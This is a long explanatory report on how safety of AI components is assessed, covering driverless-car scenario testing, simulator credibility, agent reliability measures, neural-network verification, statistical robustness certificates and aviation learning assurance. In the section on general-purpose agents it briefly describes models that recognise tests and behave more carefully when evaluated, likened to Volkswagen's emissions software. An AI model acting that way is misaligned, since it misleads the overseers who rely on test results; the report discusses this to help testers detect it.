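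Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a dangerous cut-in, and the car crashes in 2 per cent of these and never otherwise. Its real crash rate is then 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Ten thousand random encounters would include about ten cut-ins and probably no crash. If the tester makes half of the 10,000 tests dangerous cut-ins, about 100 will end in a crash. The raw crash rate is 1 per cent, but each cut-in has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

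100 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins. If they actually make up one encounter in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and more tests will not reveal the mistake. Rare failures in ordinary encounters can also distort the estimate, because each ordinary encounter now has a weight of almost 2. If the car also crashes in one ordinary encounter in 10,000, its true rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the 5,000 ordinary tests will contain no such crash, in which case the estimate will be about a sixth of the true rate. A single crash among them would push the estimate well above the true rate. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions of the tests, but an authority usually sees only one set of results.

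Liu and colleagues apply the method to whole trips. At each moment, their simulator finds the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The weight for the trip is the product of the weights at every step. In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Even a tenfold error would leave Autoware's rate far above the human rate, although an error that large would matter a great deal for a car close to the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In one, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout when another car entered at a particular relative position, and its developers later fixed this.

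The simulator identifies dangerous manoeuvres using a model of human driving in place of the car under test, so it concentrates on situations that are hard for people. An error that no human would make, such as braking for a shadow, may get hardly any extra tests.

### Measuring how representative a set of scenarios is

The weights require real frequencies, which nobody knows exactly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to compare a set of scenarios with an estimate of real conditions. They divide the operating domain into categories. In their example, five factors (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed) with two levels each give 32 categories. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

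D = ½ Σ |share of category k in the tests − share of category k in use|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For the runway detector, 5 per cent of encounters are wet in the tests and 30 per cent are wet in use, so the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

D limits how misleading the test can be. If failure rates within each category are the same in the tests and in use, the overall rates differ by at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest category rates. For the runway detector, the limit is 0.25 × 19 percentage points, or 4.75 points, which is exactly the difference between 1.95 and 6.7 per cent. Even a small D matters when the safety target is strict. If the system might fail every time in some category, a D of only 0.01 could conceal a failure rate of one in 100, fifty times the rate allowed for the runway-sign component.

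Real frequencies are estimated from limited observations, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine the observed counts with a range of prior beliefs, which gives an interval for the distance between test and real frequencies. Suppose 30 of 100 observed encounters are wet and the assessor's prior guess is 50 per cent. If the guess is given the weight of 2 observations, the estimated share of wet encounters is 30.4 per cent. If it is given the weight of 20, the estimate is 33.3 per cent. The distance from a test set with 5 per cent wet encounters is then between about 0.25 and 0.28.

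The interval shows how much the prior matters but leaves out the chance variation in a sample of 100, which would add about nine points either way. The choice of categories can also hide a mismatch between the tests and real use. If all the "adverse weather" tests use drizzle, the suite could match the real frequency of adverse weather exactly and still contain no snow. Finer categories reduce this problem, but there are soon too many to estimate the frequency of each, since ten factors with four levels each give more than a million combinations. The method is therefore better at detecting an unrepresentative set of tests than at proving that a set is representative.

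### When a simulator can stand in for the road

Most scenario tests run in simulators, so an assessor has to know how far the simulated results apply to real driving. Developers can run the same concrete scenario on a track and in the simulator, and compare braking distances, sensor readings and the car's decisions. They can also compare the behaviour of simulated traffic with recordings from public roads. These comparisons support the simulator only for the conditions they cover. For example, a simulator whose braking distances match track results on dry asphalt at up to 30 miles per hour may still be wrong about wet roads at 50.

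Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against police data from Michigan. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality, and a similar mix of crash types. But they had adjusted the error rates of the simulated drivers to fit crash statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation. They also gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding vehicles instead of simulated camera images. The estimated crash rate therefore includes crashes caused by the car's decisions but not those caused by its failure to detect other vehicles.

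Liu and colleagues' track tests were much smaller. At a normal driving speed of 20 miles per hour, a Tesla stopped or yielded correctly in all ten cases, five with a dummy car and five with a dummy child. Autoware drove a real car on the empty track while a computer supplied virtual traffic, and several kinds of crash seen in the simulator happened again. The team presents these tests as showing that the method is feasible.

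Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a formal criterion for comparing failure rates, which requires a stated level of confidence that the simulated rate is within a chosen tolerance of the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83 per cent. Another 2,000 simulated scenarios raise the confidence to 91 per cent. The developers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9 per cent) and just meets the criterion.

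After this, 50,000 simulated scenarios give a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a margin of about 0.15 points that applies only to results in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1.8 to 5 per cent, and more simulation can't narrow that range without further evidence that the simulator is accurate. If the developers keep adjusting the simulator until it agrees with the same 500 scenarios, they turn their test data into training data, so they should hold back some road results for the final check.

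Crash rates are harder to compare between simulation and the road than near-miss rates, because a small road sample will usually contain no crashes. A simulator that wrongly produces no crashes would then match the sample perfectly. Simulated and real failure rates can also agree even though the failures happen in different situations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that trust in a simulator also has to come from the quality of its physical models and its development.

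Regulators take a similar approach to simulators. The EU's 2022 rules on driverless vehicles include a framework for assessing a simulator's credibility. However, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues note in *Tests and Audit Requirements* that none of the performance requirements in those rules mentions a possible AI component. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which accompanies the new UN rules on automated driving, covers both simulator credibility and confirmatory tests. Japan's representative told the responsible UN forum that the UN rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The assessment therefore depends heavily on whether the authority's experts can tell when a maker has used a simulator for conditions in which nobody has checked it.

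### General-purpose models and agents

Unlike a sign detector, which has one task and gives the same answer to the same image, the language models behind chatbots can do thousands of tasks and can give different answers to the same input. If a hospital wanted such a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, the operating domain would include all the ways people describe chest pain, and a model that handles one wording correctly may fail on another. A single run on a fixed list of messages would reveal little about how the model handles other wordings or how much its answers to the same message vary.

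In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models as agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require research and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in the labels for 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

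Every agent attempted each task five times with the same wording, and the researchers also prepared five rewordings. In further runs, they made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They summarised the results using twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, take the same steps and use similar resources | Success varied between runs for all models |
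| Robustness | How much accuracy drops after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved in recent models; the separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the result is | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

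The measure of consistent success is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task scores 0.36. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but a hospital could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails. The second agent can fail on any task, and has about a one-in-three chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

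Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 per cent could still score well on average.

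These results come from two sets of office-type tasks, with one software set-up for each, and another language model judged the rule violations. Newer models may do better. The measure for rewording compares only average accuracy before and after, so an agent gets a perfect score even if new wording makes it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. For a safety-critical use, an assessor would need to know which answers changed.

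An agent with web access may find the answers to a fixed test set online, which is a form of data leakage. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new variants of each task and repeat them over time.

Some models also remark during a test that they appear to be in one. If a model behaves more carefully whenever its input looks like a test, the results will not carry over to real use, even if the questions closely match real ones. Regulators know this problem from ordinary software. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training could produce similar behaviour in a model without anyone intending it. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by using real requests from the intended workplace, and they can compare the results with those of a supervised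 trial there.

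## What proofs and statistical certificates of robustness establish

A neural network is robust if its outputs stay correct when its inputs are slightly altered. A network that recognises a sign in one image can miss it in another that looks the same to a person. Tests cannot rule out such failures because they check one input at a time. A mathematical proof of robustness can cover every input in a region at once, while a statistical certificate estimates how often the network gets a random input from that region wrong.

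### What a robustness property is

To a network, a grey-scale image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network is locally robust at an image x if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the output for x′ is acceptable

Here ε is the largest change allowed in any one number, not the statistical tolerance it stood for earlier. "Acceptable" usually means the label stays the same. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 in whole steps and ε is 2, each pixel can take five values, so an image of only 1,000 pixels has 5¹⁰⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, far too many to test.

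A network can meet this definition even if its original label for x is wrong. For example, a detector that never reports a sign is perfectly robust because it gives the same answer to every image, but it is useless for detecting signs. Evaluators therefore have to check separately that the network is right about x.

### How a verifier proves it

Many networks consist of nodes called ReLUs. Each adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A verifier is a program that searches the region for a counterexample, an input with an unacceptable output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

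Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU nodes, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs their sum. A verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each node can reach 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second node gives 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first node gives 0 and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

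Within each case, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly, but n nodes can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Their verifier delays splitting nodes into cases for as long as it can. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes often produced bounds that settled the rest.

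The verification method was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, and wanted to replace it with 45 small neural networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means carry on. Earlier testing had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot exclude errors between the tested points.

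Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of them closer to safety requirements than local robustness is. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead within a stated range of conditions, and it held for all 42 networks they checked. Another failed because one network's advice disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A third failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The usefulness of a proof therefore depends on how well people have specified the property. Proving that a network gives the intended advice also does not show that aircraft following it will avoid each other, because showing that requires a model of how the aircraft fly.

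Verification time depended heavily on the size of the region. For one input, proving robustness took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Checking one of the ten properties took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winning program, running on a graphics processor, took roughly two seconds per network to check the property that had once taken 110 hours. The table gives the winning program's results on some of the competition's problems.

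| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated drone | 275 | Stability | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Right advice in given encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, and outputs in the expected range or direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
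| Classifying small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether a verifier can prove it robust. VGG16 is about a hundred times the size of the traffic-sign networks, yet the program proved every property tested on VGG16 and none of those tested on the traffic-sign networks. In 36 of the 45 traffic-sign cases, no proof was possible because the program found a small change that altered the label. Difficulty also depends on the type of network, the size of the changes and how close the original image is to a different label.

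Networks trained to be easier to verify are less accurate. One such network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 8 brightness steps out of 255, classified 57 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly. The verifier could prove robustness for only 35 per cent, and both figures are far below what a driverless car would need.

A verifier's answer can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. On two small transformers, one program reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner reported proofs of 123. The designers of that problem had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof might well have gone unnoticed. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and the computer running the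 network does not use it. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that other software can check. An authority would then not have to trust the verifier itself.

### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

Verification normally requires access to the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to share. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) proposes a statistical method that needs only the network's outputs. It estimates the probability that a random change to the input of at most ε makes the network give a wrong label with high confidence. The paper assumes these changes come from causes such as a scratched lens or a disrupted signal, not from an attacker looking for the worst case.

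The tester makes several hundred or several thousand randomly altered copies of one correctly classified image. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong label. The tester then uses the Anderson–Darling test to look for evidence that these scores do not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the test finds such evidence, the tester rescales the scores with the Box–Cox transformation and tests them again. If they still do not fit, the method returns no result. Otherwise, the tester fits a bell curve to the scores and calculates the fraction of its area above a chosen confidence threshold.

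In one example, the scores of 10,000 altered copies of an image had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the image has a robustness score of about 96 per cent. Fewer than 13 per cent of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before rescaling, so the method relies heavily on that rescaling.

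*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a whole category, such as pedestrians. The tester draws images from the category at random, applies RoMA to each one the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds how far the average is likely to be from the true value for the category. The scores differed considerably between categories, which an overall average would hide.

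*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into ever smaller pieces until it has classified them all. On small networks where Exact Count could finish, the two results differed by at most 1 per cent. RoMA also took less than 16 minutes on ACAS Xu problems that Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, though this left no exact result to compare with RoMA's.

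### A proposed certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a licensing procedure based on the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar rules demand acceptable risk without giving a number or a way to measure it. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the system must withstand. In the second, the developer uses the tools to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test, and the developer must repeat it after a significant update.

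The VGG16 result contradicts the claim that exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. There is still a case for sampling, because verifiers cannot settle many questions about networks much smaller than VGG16, and access to the weights remains a problem.

Levy and Perl work through the example of an automatic emergency brake that has to detect pedestrians, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour borrowed from aviation. They divide the risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how common it is. The example is a demonstration on paper, with no test images, measured failure rate or completed certificate, and they say that full validation would require a real system.

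### Whether the certificate can support 10⁻⁹

On a bell curve, a score with a 10⁻⁹ probability of being exceeded lies about six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 10,000 random scores is typically a little less than four above it. Beyond that point the tester has no data, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that scores still follow the bell curve. Passing the Anderson–Darling test means only that the available scores show no clear departure from normality.

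Even if the fitted curve has the right shape, a small error in its width can greatly change the estimated failure probability. With 200 samples, the estimated standard deviation can by chance be 10 per cent too low, in which case a failure probability reported as 10⁻⁹ would be about 34 times higher. If the shape is wrong, the error can be far larger. Suppose one altered image in a million falls into a small pocket of the region where the network misclassifies images with high confidence. A sample of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of missing the pocket, and the fitted curve could still give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss such pockets and falsely certify an unsafe system. A proof would not miss them, because it covers every point in the region.

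The agreement with Exact Count does not resolve this. A difference of one percentage point is negligible when the robustness score is 94 per cent, but it is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The comparison is informative at failure rates of a few per cent, but at those rates a tester could count the failures among a few thousand altered images without fitting a curve.

When the scores do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes until they do, and recording what the certificate leaves out. Because the narrower range is chosen to suit the statistics, it may exclude the conditions in which the network behaves most erratically.

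The units do not match either, because RoMA estimates a probability per altered image and the limit is a rate per hour. The weights do not convert between them, since they describe how common each condition is. Electronic noise, for example, has a weight of 1 because it is always present. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If each had an independent failure probability of 10⁻⁹, there would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, 36,000 times the limit. The real rate could be much lower, since most images contain no pedestrian and one missed image seldom matters, but calculating it requires an analysis like Pai's of the runway sign.

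Hoeffding's inequality presents a further obstacle. Levy and Perl count it as an advantage that developers can calculate the required sample in advance, but they do not give the result for their own example. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99 per cent confidence, it is

n ≥ ln(2/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images

A computer processing a million images a second would need about 84,000 years, and RoMA also requires hundreds of altered copies of each image. With a more realistic 10,000 images, the margin is 1.6 percentage points, so the procedure could not certify a failure rate below 1.6%. The inequality also accounts only for the error from using a limited number of images, not for the error in each fitted curve.

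Finally, gRoMA excludes unaltered images that the network misclassifies. If a braking system's detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary images, those misses do not affect its score. The certificate would have to be combined with an ordinary accuracy test, and the combined failure rate could not be lower than the rate of ordinary misses.

### The case for a limited test

Levy and Perl reply that the alternative is worse, because documents about risk management and human oversight contain no claim about a system's behaviour that a test could refute. A second test with the same limit and the same range of changes can confirm or overturn their certificate. They accept that the tools are still academic and that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the chosen range. They also see a benefit in forcing the authority to state publicly how much risk it accepts.

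This argument works well for modest claims. If a supplier states that no more than one in 100 noisy images of a correctly recognised pedestrian leads to a miss, an independent laboratory can check the claim without seeing the weights. The same test can show that an update has made the network more sensitive to noise, or that one category is weaker than the others. The argument fails for a claimed miss rate of 10⁻⁹, because a second laboratory that fits the same kind of curve will repeat any error in its shape, and neither laboratory can expect to observe a failure. A certificate stating that rate would be repeatable but practically impossible to refute, a fault its designers also find in paperwork.

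### Which hazards small changes capture

A robustness property based on small input changes suits electronic noise, slight differences in exposure and small measurement errors, because these change each number only a little and usually leave the right answer the same. But the right answer may still have to change somewhere. ACAS Xu, for example, must switch from "clear of conflict" to a turn at some distance, and an input just beside that boundary will fail a robustness test even if the network is right.

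Glare and scratches fit the definition less well. They change some pixels a lot and leave others alone, so a small ε excludes them. An ε large enough to include them would also allow changes that erase the pedestrian from the image, and no detector could pass that test. Random sampling does not help, because independent changes to thousands of pixels look like static and almost never like a streak of sunlight. The tester instead needs a model of glare and, as with any simulator, has to show that it is realistic.

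Some of the competition's problems use such models. One set covers camera movement, and the winning program proved 93 of the set's 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, and a camera on a taxiing aircraft shakes far more.

Showing that a system resists deliberate attacks requires a proof, because an attacker will look for the rare input that random sampling misses. But the proof covers only changes within ε, and a sticker on a sign usually changes the pixels it covers by much more than that.

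A local proof covers only small changes to the images that the tester chose. It therefore does not cover many of the hazards discussed earlier, such as snow that was missing from the training data, a sign half hidden by a baggage cart, or an advertising board that looks like a sign. The chosen images also have to represent real use as carefully as any other test set. Katz and colleagues described a global version of robustness that applies to all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks. Even a global proof would show only that similar inputs get similar outputs, which could be true of a network that consistently ignores pedestrians in wheelchairs.

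## What evidence about the development process can show

Records of how a developer gathered its training data can show that the data include no signs in snow and no pedestrians in wheelchairs. Neither a test on similar data nor a proof about small changes to an image would reveal this. Such evidence supports development assurance, which aviation already relies on for conventional software.

### More rigour for graver failures

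DO-178C, aviation's guidelines for software, divides programs into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. Higher levels have longer lists and require someone other than the author to check more of the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
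|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Each decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Each statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set coverage |

Suppose the runway controller sends its alert if the component has confirmed a sign and the aircraft is moving. One test with both conditions true runs the statement that sends the alert, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the controller sends no alert. Level A needs three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the sign unconfirmed, and one with only the aircraft stationary. Without the third test, the program could pass even if it never checked whether the aircraft was moving.

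Meeting all 71 objectives of Level A does not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and nobody claims that it does.

Lower-level aircraft, which carry few passengers, are exempt from development assurance, but regulators have noticed complex technology appearing in them, according to the standards body ASTM (2026). ASTM began work on this possible gap in March.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's counterpart for learned components is learning assurance. The agency developed it in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn it into detailed specifications. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes EASA's version as a W, which adds phases for training and for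 verifying the model. The developer verifies the model after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware.

The developer first has to translate the operating domain, the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi, into conditions on the images. "Dusk" becomes a range of brightness, and "85 metres away" becomes a minimum height in pixels. An assessor should check each translation, because later steps will not expose a mistake. If the developer sets the minimum brightness too high, the training and test data will both leave out the darkest evenings, and the omission will not lower the test score.

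The developer then writes data requirements, preferably before collecting any data. For the sign detector, the developer might require 300 approaches in rain at night from at least 20 airports (invented figures). As quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would require data that are traceable and accurately represent the conditions of use. An assessor can pick a few images and ask which flight, camera and processing steps they came from. If the developer can't answer, the dataset may contain undetected duplicates or altered images.

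The assessor can judge data quality by having experts relabel a random sample. If 12 of 400 labels are wrong, the error rate in the whole set is about 3 per cent, give or take 1.7 points. That error rate may be tolerable when the target miss rate is 10 per cent per image, but not when it is one in a thousand.

The assessor also looks for gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that the operating domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into cells, each covering one range of values for every parameter. A reviewer can then see that the cells for snow contain no data, provided that somebody listed snow as a parameter. But a domain can have a million cells, and Pai's 26,393 test images could then fill less than 3 per cent of them. The developer must therefore argue that each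 empty cell either describes conditions that cannot occur or closely resembles a cell that contains data, and the assessor must judge that argument.

The developer records the network's design, the training settings, the software versions and every training run, including the discarded ones. The assessor can ask the developer to repeat the training from different random starting weights. Suppose five runs give miss rates of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 17 per cent. The developer will want to submit the network with 8 per cent, but the last result suggests that the method sometimes produces a much worse network, and might do so again in a later retraining.

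Verification of the trained model covers most of what earlier sections described. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* lists limits on the generalisation error, tests against each requirement, and evidence that the model is stable and robust across the whole operating domain. The assessor checks whether the tests match the requirements and whether the developer set the pass marks before testing.

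Engineers then have to fit the model to the target hardware. They may round its weights to 256 possible values or remove weights that contribute little. The assessor should compare the outputs of the original and modified models on the same images, because both could miss 10 per cent of signs but not the same ones. The sign detector also has to process twelve images in about 1.2 seconds, so each image may take no more than a tenth of a second, even in the worst case.

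Finally, people outside the training team recheck the data and results. They can search for test images that also appear in the training set, repeat the tests on the installed version, and confirm that the file in the aircraft is identical to the one that passed.

### What EASA would admit, and when

EASA classifies AI systems by their relationship to the people using them. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The runway alert is Level 1, and a version that braked automatically under the pilot's supervision would be Level 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA treats the severity of a failure as a separate criterion and told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may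 be. It would also exclude learning in service.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical functions. It considers "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can follow, unsuitable for such functions. Learning assurance only partly addresses this objection, because it documents how people developed a network but not why the network produced a particular output. EASA has separate requirements for explaining outputs to users, but an explanation that helps a pilot may not be detailed enough for an investigator.

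None of this is binding yet. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA had also not yet published the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) had scheduled further AI proposals for the first and fourth quarters of the year, so the programme is running late. The plan gives 2027 as the expected date for a final decision on the November specifications.

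### The industry standards

Authorities often accept an industry standard as a way to show compliance, so that each applicant does not have to negotiate its own method. For learned components in aviation, the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are jointly writing a standard that defines the development process from the component's requirements onwards. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, described it as a draft in October.

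Authorities can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not cover. The UK CAA has consulted on one for machine learning, and its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to EASA's first guidance. Special conditions let a project proceed, but applicants in different countries may have to produce different evidence for the same network.

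Road vehicles have a comparable scheme of levels. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings combine to give a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works normally but the software classifies a white lorry as sky.

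ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. It requires the developer to derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, and to give each data set its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. The developer must also analyse how errors in the data or the model could lead to a hazard, choose design measures against them, test the result, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring continues after release. The document doesn't supply an error rate for each component, so the developer has to justify one. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

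### From a good process to a low risk

A developer may complete every step of the development process and keep good records. To conclude from this that the system will rarely hurt anyone, an authority has to assume that the records describe what people actually did, that the process removes nearly every departure from the requirements, and that a system meeting its requirements would be safe.

A signature on a review shows that somebody accepted the work, but not how carefully they checked it. Tan cites research in which both experts and beginners overlooked errors made by automated aids, and training alone did not prevent this. If a program proposes labels for 100,000 images and a person spends two seconds approving each, the record will show 100,000 human checks, completed in about 56 hours. EASA considers that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently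 verifies its output, and that it otherwise needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A second AI model may be a poor verifier because both models may agree on the same wrong label. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated.

Whether the process removes nearly all faults is harder to establish. Rushby, developing an idea of Littlewood's, proposed a way to connect this kind of evidence with a failure rate:

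P(failure) = P(the software has a fault) × P(failure, if it has one)

An assessor might be 99.9 per cent sure that a simple reactor protection program has no faults, and might accept that even a faulty version would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the 10⁻³ chance of a fault by the 10⁻⁴ chance that a faulty version fails on a given demand gives a failure probability of at most one in ten million per demand, far lower than testing alone could show.

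The 99.9 per cent is hard to justify. Software at Level A has to meet only two more objectives than software at Level B, with twelve more independent checks, yet its permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower. Nobody has shown that the extra work reduces failures a hundredfold. The excellent safety record of airliners, which defenders of the method cite, is good evidence that the whole arrangement works. But that arrangement also includes backup systems, trained pilots, cautious design and decades of learning from accidents, so we can't tell from the record how much the software process contributes.

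For a learned component, the first factor in Rushby's formula is 1, because everyone expects some wrong answers to remain. The formula then reduces to the component's failure rate, which somebody has to measure. Good process evidence makes that measurement more trustworthy, for example by showing that the test data stayed separate from the training data, but it can't replace it. Process evidence is therefore weaker support for a neural network than for the controller that sends the alert, even if both teams worked equally carefully.

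### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

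MCAS was working as Boeing had designed it. It could act on data from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and start again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had rated unintended activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other effects of a failed sensor that the crews faced while diagnosing the problem, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

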